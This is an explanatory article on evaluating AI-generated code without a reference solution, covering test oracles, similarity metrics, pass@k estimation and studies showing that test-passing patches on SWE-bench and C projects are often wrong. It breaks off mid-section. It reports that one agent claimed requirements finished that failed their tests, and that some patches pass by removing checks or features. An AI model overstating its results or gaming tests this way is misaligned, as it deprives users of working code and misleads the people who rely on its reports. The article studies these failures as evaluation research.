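# Measuring the quality of generated code without a reference solution: passing tests and hallucination-free output as proxies

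## Judging generated code with no correct answer to compare it with

Large language models write programs from descriptions in ordinary language. People who request a program or compare two models need to know whether the code does what was described. The simplest check would be to compare it with a program known to be correct, but for most new code no such program exists. Evaluators therefore rely on other checks, most commonly running the code on a few inputs with known answers and looking up whether every package, function and parameter in it exists.

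A *specification* describes what the code should do, usually in a sentence or a paragraph of English, sometimes with an example or two. A *reference solution* is a program that people accept as correct and can compare other programs with. A *test* is an input with an expected result or a condition that the result must meet, and a *test suite* is a set of tests. The *oracle* is whatever determines whether the output for a given input is right, such as an answer key, a trusted program or a person. A *proxy* is a check that stands in for correctness, which nobody can observe directly. Passing the tests is one proxy, and having no invented names in the code is another.

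### A small task and four programs

Suppose the specification reads "return the second largest distinct value in a list of integers", and a model produces these four candidates in the programming language Python:

```python
import heapq

def candidate_a(xs):
    values = sorted(set(xs))
    return values[-2] if len(values) > 1 else None

def candidate_b(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[-2]

def candidate_c(xs):
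    return heapq.nth_largest(2, set(xs))

def candidate_d(xs):
    values = sorted(set(xs))
    if len(values) < 2:
        raise ValueError("no second value")
    return values[-2]
```

In candidate A, `set` removes repeated values, `sorted` puts the rest in ascending order, and `[-2]` picks the second from the end. If the list has fewer than two distinct values, A returns `None`, Python's marker for "no value". Candidate B works the same way but doesn't remove repeats. Given 5, 5, 3, it sorts the list into 3, 5, 5 and returns 5, although the second largest distinct value is 3.

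Candidate C calls `heapq.nth_largest`. Python's `heapq` library has a function called `nlargest` but no `nth_largest`, so C stops with an error on every input. A name like this, which does not exist where the code looks it up, is a *hallucinated identifier*. Code is *hallucination-free* when the check in use finds no such names in it (some researchers use "hallucination" for a much wider range of faults). Candidate D behaves like A, except that it raises an error where A returns `None`, a case the specification leaves open.

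Suppose the evaluator has two tests. For the list 1, 2, 3 the answer should be 2, and for 4, 9, 7 it should be 7. The table gives the results for these two inputs and two more that the evaluator did not think of.

| Candidate | [1, 2, 3] (test) | [4, 9, 7] (test) | [5, 5, 3] | [5, 5] | Do all names exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 3 | None | yes |
| B | 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| C | error | error | error | error | no |
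| D | 2 | 7 | 3 | error | yes |

Both checks throw out C and let the other three through, including B, which is wrong.

### The oracle problem

Software testers faced this difficulty long before language models could program. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in their 2015 survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. The *oracle problem* is the challenge of making that distinction for a given input. A computer can produce a million lists of integers in moments, but it is harder to know the right output for each. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) notes that testing software written by AI agents likewise requires both an input and a judgement of the output, and that a language model can supply the judgement but may get it wrong.

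The older literature is of limited help. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that Barr and colleagues collected, 317 concern oracles that work from a formal specification, meaning one in a notation precise enough for a machine to check behaviour against. "Return the second largest distinct value" is an English sentence, so most of that work does not apply until somebody translates the sentence into such a notation. Other methods detect faults that are obvious without a specification, such as crashes. These methods catch C, but they would also flag D on the list 5, 5, where the error is deliberate and nothing in the specification rules it out. When no automatic method works, the remaining oracle is a person, who may know about expectations that nobody wrote down, but whose time is expensive.

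The survey defines the "ground truth" as a conceptual oracle that always gives the right answer. According to the survey, nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, also limits automatic checking. It states that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. Giving the right output on every input is such a property, so no tool can correctly decide, for every program and specification, whether the program meets the specification. People can still prove particular programs correct, but they need a formal specification and a separate proof for each program.

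Everyone else samples the program's behaviour or inspects its text. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, therefore ask how likely a program is to be wrong on a typical input, drawn from a distribution that represents expected use, rather than whether it is right on all inputs. The answer can depend heavily on the distribution. Candidate B, for example, is wrong on lists of two or more numbers only when the largest value occurs more than once. If the lists contain three whole numbers drawn at random from 1 to 1,000, B is wrong on about one list in 670. If the three numbers are drawn from 1 to 5, as they might be for star ratings, B is wrong on 28% of lists.

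### Similarity to a reference text

Before tests became the norm, researchers often scored generated code by how closely its text resembled a reference solution. The usual measure was BLEU, a metric from machine translation that counts the short runs of words or symbols two texts share and penalises a candidate for being too short. BLEU can give wrong code a high score, because a single symbol can change what a program does. *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a function for computing an average that ends in "return x" where the reference has "return y". The function returns the wrong quantity but scores 95.47 out of 100.

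Their remedy, CodeBLEU, is a weighted sum of four scores. The first is BLEU, and the second is a version of BLEU that gives extra weight to the programming language's keywords. The third compares the grammatical structure of the two programs, and the fourth compares their data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others. In the averaging example, the grammatical structures match, and only the data flow reveals the mistake. Ren and colleagues found that CodeBLEU agreed with human programmers' scores better than BLEU did.

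CodeBLEU agrees better with programmers' ratings than BLEU does, but it is still not a good test of correctness. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that a vast number of different programs behave exactly like any given reference, and comparing texts cannot account for them all. They also computed BLEU for programs from Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and found that the scores of right and wrong programs overlapped heavily. Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022) compared six similarity measures, including BLEU and CodeBLEU, with developers' grades in *Out of the BLEU*. On a set of one-line Python tasks, none of the six could reliably identify the better of two models when the models' scores differed by less than five points out of 100.

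More recently, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Beyond BLEU*, which studied a model that translates machine code back into a more readable form. They generated 1,024 random programs, each of which prints a checksum of its intermediate results, so a faulty translation would normally print a different number. For programs compiled without optimisation, 338 translations produced the right checksum and 228 ran incorrectly or crashed. Both groups averaged 0.77 on the standard form of BLEU. Across all the measures and settings they tried, the correlation between similarity and correctness ranged from −0.13 to 0.35, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

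*CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 115 tasks in concurrent programming, where several parts of a program run at once. It judged correctness with a model checker, which works through the possible orderings of those parts within fixed limits. For the text comparison, it used only the structural and data-flow components of CodeBLEU, which should be the closest to meaning. The small model zephyr:7b solved 4 tasks on its first attempt and scored 0.53 for similarity, while wizardcoder:33b solved 48 and scored 0.46.

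The April 2026 survey *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* describes the similarity measures BLEU and CodeBLEU as increasingly marginal in research on code generation, and pass@k, a score computed from test results, as the standard. Even a better similarity measure wouldn't help when there is no reference solution, because it would have nothing to compare the generated code with.

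### What "no ground truth" can mean

"No ground truth" can describe quite different situations in coding tasks. *CODE-DITING* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorts evaluation methods by whether they require a reference solution, a set of tests, or neither. This classification covers what the evaluator has available, but not whether the specification determines a right answer, which it may fail to do even when the evaluator has plenty of tests.

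The easiest case is having tests but no reference solution. Someone works out the right output for a handful of inputs, and the evaluator runs the code on them. Benchmarks use only the tests for scoring, even when their makers also have solutions. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues published with their study, has 164 hand-written tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each. One task asks for the largest negative and the smallest positive integer in a list, with `None` in place of either if it is missing. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) shows a Codex program for this task that crashes when the list has no negative numbers, because it tries to take the maximum of `None`. A test using the list 2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7, for which the correct output is `None` and 1, exposes the fault. *MultiPL-E* follows the usual rule that a program counts as correct only if it passes every test. The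 tests therefore provide an oracle for this task, but only for the inputs their writers chose.

Outside benchmarks, a developer who asks for a new function often has neither tests nor a reference solution to check it against. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) treats this as the typical case in code evaluation. The evaluator can still check that the names in the code exist, because this requires only a list of what the libraries contain. To judge anything more, the evaluator could ask a language model to write tests, compare several programs for the same task, or pay a reviewer. For some programs, even a careful reviewer cannot supply the correct answers. Barr and colleagues recall the old term "non-testable programs" for software whose purpose is to find out something that nobody yet knows.

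Generated code is hardest to judge when the specification leaves the right answer open. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, define a requirement as ambiguous for code generation when it has two plausible interpretations, *I* and *I′*, whose expected outputs differ for at least one input *x*: *F_I*(*x*) ≠ *F_I′*(*x*). One of their examples is an instruction to remove duplicate occurrences from a list. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, a program might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or drop every number that occurs twice and return 1, 3, 5.

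The task of finding the second largest distinct value meets the condition for the list `[5, 5]`. Returning `None` and raising an error are both sensible responses, and the specification, unlike that of the HumanEval task, doesn't state which is correct. If the word "distinct" were removed from the specification, even B would be a defensible reading.

When a task description is open in this way, the tests settle it in favour of whatever the test writer had in mind. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) describes a task from MBPP, another widely used benchmark, which asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers with text. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind. The tests required the largest *integer*, a restriction the description never mentioned, so failing them is poor evidence that the model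 cannot program.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A proxy can pass an incorrect program, which is a *false acceptance*, or fail a correct one, which is a *false rejection*. The false acceptance rate, α, is the share of incorrect programs that the check accepts, and the false rejection rate, β, is the share of correct programs that it rejects. Because the two rates have different denominators, a check can do well on one and badly on the other. In their survey, Barr and colleagues call an oracle *sound* if everything it accepts is right and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right. They note that, in general, an oracle cannot be both. Their definitions concern single runs, but if we apply them to whole programs, a sound check has α = 0 and a complete one has β = 0.

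A program counts as correct if it does the right thing wherever the specification determines what that is. Of the four candidates, A and D are correct and B and C are not, so the *true success rate*, q, is 2/4. Both correct programs and one of the two incorrect ones pass both tests, so the *pass rate*, p, is 3/4, with α = 1/2 and β = 0. The check on names happens to give the same figures.

The effect of adding one more test depends on the test. If the evaluator adds the list 5, 5, 3 with the expected answer 3, B fails, D still passes, and both error rates are zero for these four programs. If the evaluator instead adds the list 5, 5 with the expected answer `None`, which a test writer who had just read candidate A might well choose, both B and D fail. This removes the false acceptance but raises β to 1/2 and lowers the pass rate to 1/4, half the true success rate. The same four programs thus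 score 3/4, 2/4 and 1/4 on three reasonable-looking test suites.

Whether it is a mistake to fail D depends on the convention for counting programs as correct. A user whose other code expects `None` would say that D was already wrong and that the stricter test correctly failed it. On that view, the true success rate is 1/4, and the test suite that includes `None` measures it exactly. The user could have ruled D out by adding one clause to the specification.

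## How test runs become a score

A benchmark records the same kind of results as those for candidates A to D, but on a larger scale. For each task, the evaluator has the model generate *n* programs, runs each one on the task's tests, and counts it as a pass only if it passes every test. If *c* of the programs pass, *c*/*n* estimates the pass rate *p* for that task. The benchmark's score is normally the average over all its tasks.

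Generated code may delete files or send data over the network, so evaluators run it in a *sandbox*, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. Chen and colleagues built theirs on gVisor, software that imitates the host computer's resources so the program doesn't touch the real ones. They also added firewall rules to block any network connection the experiment didn't need.

Evaluators also need a time limit, since a program may never finish, and the limit affects the score. Chen and colleagues allowed three seconds when they tested Codex on APPS, a large set of programming problems at three difficulty levels. Codex generated 1,000 programs per problem and solved 3.2% of the competition problems, the hardest level. Counting programs as correct if they ran out of time without giving a wrong answer would have raised this to 5.9%.

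The *harness*, the software that runs the tests, has to read the results correctly. In *SWE-Factory* (2025), a system for building benchmarks, the harness uses the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, rather than searching the printed log, which a harness can misread. The exit codes agreed with manual inspection in every case.

### pass@k

Models give different programs each time they attempt a task, so evaluators often report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* programs passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues took the measure from earlier work, which generated *k* programs per task and checked whether any of them passed. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, still use this check to sort problems, with 16 programs for each. The small model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B failed all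 16 times on 59.62% of the problems that people had labelled introductory.

The trouble with generating exactly *k* programs is that each task scores either 0 or 1, so luck plays a large part. Chen and colleagues therefore generated more programs than they needed (200 per task, for values of *k* up to 100) and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction on the right is the share of all possible groups of *k* programs, chosen from the *n*, that contain no passing program.

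Suppose 3 of 10 programs pass. For pass@1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, which is *c*/*n*. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs from the ten and 21 ways to choose five from the seven that failed, so the result is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917.

A simpler formula gives a biased estimate of pass@k. If each program passes independently with probability *p*, then *k* programs all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^k, so the true pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^k. The simpler formula replaces *p* with the observed pass rate, which is 0.30 here. For *k* = 5, this gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832.

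If *p* were 0.30, 0.832 would be exactly right, but the evaluator doesn't know *p*, and a model with *p* = 0.30 might pass once or five times in ten instead of three. Over many repetitions of the experiment, the simple formula would average 0.760, because its result falls further when *c* is low than it rises when *c* is high. The formula with combinations is preferable, even though it gives 0.917 here, because it would average 0.832, the true value. Any single result can still be too high or too low.

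Chen and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The number of passing programs follows a binomial distribution, so the expected value of the fraction is

```
E[ C(n−c, k) / C(n, k) ]
  = Σ  C(n−i, k) / C(n, k) · C(n, i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−i)
  = Σ  C(n−k, i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−i)
  = (1−p)^k · Σ  C(n−k, i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−k−i)
  = (1−p)^k
```

with each sum running from *i* = 0 to *n* − *k*. The second step works because C(n, i) · C(n−i, k) and C(n, k) · C(n−k, i) both count the ways to divide *n* programs into *i* passes, *k* chosen failures and the rest. The last sum adds up all the probabilities of a binomial distribution with *n* − *k* trials, so it equals 1. Put less formally, any *k* of the *n* programs are themselves *k* independent attempts, and averaging over every such group uses all the data without shifting the expected result.

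The bias matters when people compare scores. Chen and colleagues found that the simple formula still gives too low a score when *n* is more than five times *k*, and that the error shrinks as *n* grows. If two teams tested the same model on the same tasks, the team that generated more programs would tend to report the higher score.

Evaluators also have to calculate pass@k separately for each task before averaging. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval tasks on which Codex passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The chance of at least one pass in ten attempts (pass@10) is about 1.00, 0.84 and 0.05 for these tasks, which averages 0.63. Averaging the three probabilities first and then calculating pass@10 would give 0.99.

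A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which of the *k* programs passed. The largest Codex model scored 28.8% for pass@1, 46.8% for pass@10 and 72.3% for pass@100. Codex-S, a version with further training, produced at least one passing program among 100 attempts for 77.5% of tasks. Chen and colleagues then picked one of the 100 programs without using the tests, choosing the one with the highest average probability per token (a short piece of generated text). That program passed for only 44.5% of tasks.

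Temperature controls how varied a model's output is, and the best value also depends on the metric. For one mid-sized Codex model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The two scores for the same model may therefore come from quite different programs.

For the four candidates and the original two tests, *n* is 4 and *c* is 3. pass@1 is 0.75, and pass@2 is 1, because any two of the candidates include at least one that passes. But B and C are both wrong, and they are one of the six possible pairs, so the chance that two candidates include a *correct* one is 5/6. The formula corrects for the limited number of programs but not for mistakes in the tests.

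### Benchmarks built from existing software

Each HumanEval task is to write one short function. Much real programming consists of changing existing software, where the evaluator has to check that the change works and that it hasn't broken anything else.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, the best-known benchmark of this kind, from GitHub, where developers report problems as *issues* and submit changes as *pull requests*. They started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept those that the projects had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. They ran each pull request's tests twice, first without the rest of the change and then with it. A test that failed the first time and passed the second is *fail-to-pass*, and a test that passed both times is *pass-to-pass*. They discarded any pull request without a fail-to-pass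 test.

Jimenez and colleagues also discarded cases where the first run stopped because a name was missing. Such an error suggests that the tests call a function the developer had not yet written, and a model could not guess its name. In the end, 2,294 tasks remained.

The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) notes that the model does not see the tests. The harness applies the model's change to the old code and runs both kinds of test, and the issue counts as resolved only if all of them pass. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that a partial fix therefore scores the same as a fix that breaks something else, or as no usable change.

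Every SWE-bench task has a reference solution, the developer's own fix, but the harness doesn't compare the model's code with it. The fix only determines which tests count as fail-to-pass and which as pass-to-pass, so a model can solve the problem in a completely different way. The tests may still suit the developer's fix better than other solutions, and some tasks are faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a related benchmark, are broken.

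Most failures in a more recent benchmark, *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), came from not fixing the bug rather than from breaking other features. The benchmark tested 15 *agents* (models that can use tools such as a browser or a command line) on bugs in interactive software. Each task has one test for the faulty behaviour and another for features that should stay the same. The best agent passed both on 59.0% of tasks, and nine agents passed both on fewer than half. All 15 agents passed the second test at least 97.5% of the time.

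### All the tests or a share of them

All-or-nothing scoring gives zero both to a program that fails one test in a hundred and to one that fails them all. The alternative is to average the share of tests that each program passes. Suppose the evaluator adds the list 5, 5, 3 as a third test for the four candidates. A and D pass all three tests, B passes two, and C passes none. The average share is 67%, while the all-or-nothing score is 50%. The difference comes entirely from B, which gets two-thirds of a point although it is wrong.

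Chen and colleagues decided against using the share of tests passed. The APPS paper had reported both scores, but according to Chen and colleagues it included the share only because so few programs passed every test that the stricter score was very noisy. That is still the best reason to report the share, since it can show which models are getting closer when nearly all of them score zero on the stricter measure.

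In repository benchmarks, the share of tests passed also depends heavily on which tests the evaluator counts. The average SWE-bench task has 120.8 tests, of which 9.1 are fail-to-pass. The old code already passes the others, so a model that changed nothing would pass about 92% of the tests. Evaluators who want a meaningful share therefore count only the fail-to-pass tests.

Programs can pass a high share of their tests on average even when very few pass all of them. If a program passes each of 50 tests with probability 0.95, and the results are independent, it passes all 50 only 8% of the time. In practice the results are not independent, because one mistake often causes several failures. If the tests for each task all passed or failed together, the average share of tests passed per task would equal the share of tasks with every test passed.

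*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) found an unusually wide gap between tests passed and assignments completed. The two leading models passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. The benchmark has 101 assignments in 101 real software projects and places each agent in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a brief handover note and must find out the remaining requirements from colleagues and company records.

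In *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that the average assignment's reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines of code across 60 files. An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the fail-to-pass tests and completed eight assignments, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed seven. The two scores rank the models in opposite orders, but neither difference means much. With 101 assignments, a 95% confidence interval for Astra's completion rate runs from about 4% to 15%.

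To check whether the agents had simply failed to ask the right questions, the researchers gave two of the models, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start. The share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points for both, but neither completed any more assignments than before. Astra passed almost 79% of the tests and still completed only eight assignments. Better instructions therefore appear to help a great deal when the score is the share of tests passed, but not at all when it is the number of assignments completed.

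I would not expect the agents' own reports to settle the matter either.

 Of the 826 requirements that Claude Opus 5.5 reported as finished, 255 failed their tests, according to Cornelißen.

The gap also appears on smaller tasks. *Stripe evals* (Prasad, Mak and Kurse, 2026) tested 14 agents on writing code that connects to Stripe's payment services, in 69 scenarios. The agents averaged 78.1% when each criterion earned partial credit, and 29.4% when a solution had to meet every necessary criterion. The choice of score again affected the ranking. Without Stripe's add-on for agents, Fable 5.1 scored higher than Sonnet 5.5 with partial credit (79.5% to 78.0%) but lower on the strict score (25.4% to 29.4%).

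The all-or-nothing score matters more to someone who wants to use the code, since a payment page that meets most of its requirements may still charge the wrong amount. But a single faulty test can make a task impossible to pass, whereas it would take only a fraction off the share of tests passed. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) reports both scores, with separate figures for fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, so readers can see which kind of test the points come from.

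### How much a run of passes can establish

These scores describe a model's performance across many programs. Generating 200 programs per task instead of ten gives a more precise estimate of the pass rate, but it adds no new test inputs. Someone about to use one particular program needs to know how often that program will fail, and how well the tests can estimate this depends on the number and choice of inputs.

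Suppose that a program fails on a fraction *θ* of the inputs it will meet in use. The evaluator draws *m* inputs at random from that use, independently of each other, and knows the right answer for each. The program passes them all with probability (1 − *θ*)^m. If this probability is below 5%, a clean run is good evidence that the failure rate is lower than *θ*. Solving (1 − *θ*)^m = 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the run at 95% confidence:

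*θ* = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

| Random inputs passed, with no failures | Failure rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | above 78% |
| 8 | above 31% |
| 100 | above 3% |
| 299 | above 1% |
| 2,995 | above 0.1% |

For larger *m*, 3/*m* is a good approximation. Each tenfold increase in reliability takes about ten times as many tests, and someone has to supply the right answer for each one.

The 95% means that a program with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass on all 299 random inputs less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that a program which passed has a failure rate below 1%, because that probability also depends on how often the model writes unreliable programs.

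Candidate B fails on one in 670 lists of three numbers from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 64% chance of passing 299 random tests. The evaluator could then correctly conclude that B fails on fewer than 1% of such lists, but B would still be wrong. This 1% bound holds only for the distribution that supplied the test inputs, so it does not apply to the star ratings, where B fails 28% of the time.

The calculation does not apply to HumanEval, which has about eight tests per task, because those tests are not a random sample from real use. The true failure rate of a program that passes could be much lower or much higher than the 31% in the row for eight inputs.

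Hand-picked tests are better at catching mistakes than random ones when the person choosing them knows where programs tend to go wrong. The list 5, 5, 3 exposes B's mistake in a single test. With random lists of three numbers from 1 to 1,000, the evaluator would need about 2,000 lists for a 95% chance of catching it. But the failure on 5, 5, 3 doesn't show how often B would fail in use.

Hand-picked tests do worse when the person choosing them overlooks a case that the program also fails to handle. The lists [1, 2, 3] and [4, 9, 7] contain no repeated values, and a hundred more lists without repeats would never catch program B's error. Eight lists of three random star ratings each would catch it 93% of the time.

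The fail-to-pass tests in SWE-bench are also hand-picked by developers who had a particular bug in mind and usually a particular fix. They are well suited to showing whether that bug remains, but they may miss a new mistake in a model's fix that wasn't in the developer's. In 60% of the tasks, there is only one fail-to-pass test.

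## Wrong code that passes the tests

Candidate B passes the original two tests because neither uses a list that repeats its largest value, such as 5, 5, 3. False acceptance can also happen when a test uses the right input but its *assertion*, the part that checks the output, is too weak. B returns 5 for 5, 5, 3, so it would pass a test that checked only that the answer is a number from the list. The harness can also record a failed run as a pass. If it counts every program as passing unless "FAILED" appears in the log, candidate C could pass by crashing before the test prints anything.

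These examples come from *automated program repair*, a field older than large language models, in which software searches for a change to existing code, called a *patch*, that makes failing tests pass. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Qi and colleagues re-ran patches from early repair tools. Some test harnesses had checked only a weak stand-in for the program's output. In the tests for the programming language PHP, the patched PHP interpreter was even used in checking its own results. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) reports that most of the test-passing patches Qi and colleagues examined amounted to deleting the feature in question. It also cites another early study, in which Martinez and colleagues inspected 84 test-passing patches for Java programs by hand and judged only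 11 correct.

### More inputs for HumanEval

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, the best-known attempt to fix the shortage of test inputs in HumanEval. EvalPlus uses a language model to generate some starting inputs, then produces many more by *type-aware mutation*, which makes small changes suited to the type of data, such as removing or repeating an item in a list.

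Repeating the last item of the list 1, 2, 3 gives 1, 2, 3, 3. B returns 3 for this list, but the right answer is 2. Repeating the 1 or the 2, or removing an item, would not expose B's error, so the method relies on generating many variants. The enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, has about 80 times as many tests as the original. For the models it affected most, pass@k fell by 19.3% to 28.9% of its original value, depending on *k*.

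EvalPlus used a reference solution to get the correct output for each new input. It counted a program as wrong if its output differed from the reference solution's on any input the task allowed. This standard is reasonable for short functions with precise descriptions, but it is harder to apply to large projects, where descriptions are looser and a test may need files, settings and other packages to run.

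### Patches for real projects

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI selected after 93 software developers reviewed the benchmark for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. Wang and colleagues examined 877 patches that passed the set's tests. The patches came from three agents, CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands, which each attempted all 500 tasks.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed along with the original fix, so a patch can break a feature that other files test and still pass. Wang and colleagues therefore began by running every available test file, and 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed at least one test that the developer's fix passed. They excluded tests of coding style and any relevant tests that gave inconsistent results over 20 runs on the developer's fix. In one case, an agent had changed how the web framework Django encodes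 session data, and a test of the matching decoding function failed. The projects' own developers wrote all these tests, so a failure means that the patch broke behavior the developers expected.

Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to look for mistakes that existing tests would miss. It finds functions that an agent's patch affects and that the developers' tests call directly. It then shows a language model the agent's patch and the developer's fix, and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on both versions and keeps it only if one version passes every time and the other fails at least once.

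PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Running all the developers' tests had caught only 45 of these. On the 133 patches where two general-purpose test generators could be tried, they found no differences, while PatchDiff found differences for 56.

One of the differences concerned SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Users had reported that with automatic evaluation turned off, creating a point with ordinary coordinates produced the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". CodeStory's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error and passed the tests, but it also let users create points with imaginary coordinates. The developer's fix kept the check and corrected it.

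A patch that behaves differently from the developer's fix may still be correct, because the issue may allow both behaviours. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled 77 of the 260 patches and compared each with the issue, the tests and the project's code. One author judged the patches and discussed ambiguous cases with a second. They found 22 patches wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51.

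Half of the 22 wrong patches did what the issue asked but broke something else, as the SymPy patch did. Another six fixed the problem for only some valid inputs. Three made unrelated changes that altered the program's behaviour, and two contained coding errors, such as trying to catch a type of error that the code never defined.

The 51 undecided patches resemble candidates A and D on the list 5, 5. In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when users saved a figure in a particular format. CodeStory's patch left out the object that caused the crash, so the object was missing when the figure was loaded again, whereas the developer's fix kept it available. The issue required only that the crash stop and did not specify whether the object had to be available after loading.

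If the sample is representative, about 11% of the 877 patches were wrong, which inflated the three agents' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points. This estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong, and if all of them were, the share would be about 31%. The sample is also small. In it, 22 of 77 patches were wrong, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 39%.

The 11% is a share of the accepted patches, so it differs from the false acceptance rate α, which is the share of wrong patches that pass the tests. The three agents made 1,500 attempts, of which 623 failed the tests. If all 623 were wrong, then about 96 of 719 wrong attempts passed, and α was about 13%. For the four candidates and their original two tests, 1/3 of the accepted programs were wrong and α was 1/2.

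In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for weak tests in SWE-bench Verified and in SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 tasks. Their tool uses the language model GPT-4o to find a suitable place in the project for new tests and to write them. If an agent's patch and the developer's fix give different results on a new test, two authors with four years' experience in software testing review the case and agree on whether the original tests were inadequate.

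In one example, a function in the charting library seaborn had to fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test used data points missing both their *x* and *y* values. An IBM agent's code removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. The code passed the test but failed when Yu and colleagues tried data with only an *x* value missing, which the issue also required it to handle.

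They found inadequate tests for 36 tasks. Twenty-six of these were in SWE-bench Verified, even though the 93 developers had reviewed it. The new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches (15.7%) that had passed on those 26 tasks. This rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because it covers only tasks where the method had already found a weakness. The method also needs a passing patch to compare with the developer's fix, so it cannot examine tasks that no agent has solved.

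The same study found mistakes in how the harness read test logs. SWE-bench uses text-matching rules to extract each test's name and result. In some Django logs, this information runs over two lines, and the harness mistook the comment "Regression for #9362" for a test name. Yu and colleagues wrote better rules, which changed the recorded list of required tests for more than half of the tasks in both versions of the benchmark. With the corrected lists, 64 patches that had passed in SWE-bench Lite and 79 in SWE-bench Verified turned out to fail the projects' existing tests.

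Together, the new tests and the corrected log reading exposed 176 wrong patches in SWE-bench Lite and 169 in SWE-bench Verified. Rankings changed for 18 of 44 agents on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%. After the corrections, both scored 53.6%.

### When no test covers the change

Every SWE-bench task has at least one fail-to-pass test, but many real changes come without one. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied 212 past changes to eight open-source projects written mainly in C. The median bug fix was four lines and the median new feature was 15. They set each change as a task for GPT-4o and two smaller models, and ran the project's test suite on the result where they could.

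Two PhD students then independently inspected the code for all 212 changes, including code that had failed the tests. They compared it with the human version and traced what it would do with inputs that triggered the bug or used the new feature. Their verdicts agreed in every case.

Chong and colleagues do not report how many test-passing patches were wrong, but their results for each project give a minimum. In FFmpeg, a program for processing audio and video, 56 of GPT-4o's patches passed the test suite. The students judged only 10 of its FFmpeg patches correct, so at least 46 of the 56 were wrong. The table applies the same subtraction to all seven projects that had a test suite.

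| Project | GPT-4o patches that passed the suite | GPT-4o patches judged correct | Passing patches that must be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg | 56 | 10 | at least 46 |
| wolfSSL | 17 | 3 | at least 14 |
| Collections-C | 16 | 12 | at least 4 |
| jansson | 15 | 12 | at least 3 |
| libhl | 13 | 11 | at least 2 |
| Bison | 5 | 10 | – |
| packcc | 2 | 2 | – |
| Total | 124 | 60 | at least 69 |

So at least 56% of the passing patches were wrong, several times the estimate for SWE-bench Verified. Models newer than GPT-4o would probably make fewer mistakes, but the tests would be no better at catching the ones that remained. For eight of the FFmpeg tasks, GPT-4o returned the code unchanged and still passed, because the suite had no test for the bug.

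### Security patches that only stop the crash

Security flaws are often reported with a *proof of concept*, an input that triggers the flaw and typically crashes the program. The same input can then test a patch, which passes if the program no longer crashes. But a patch can pass by blocking the crash where it happens, without fixing the mistake elsewhere in the code that caused it.

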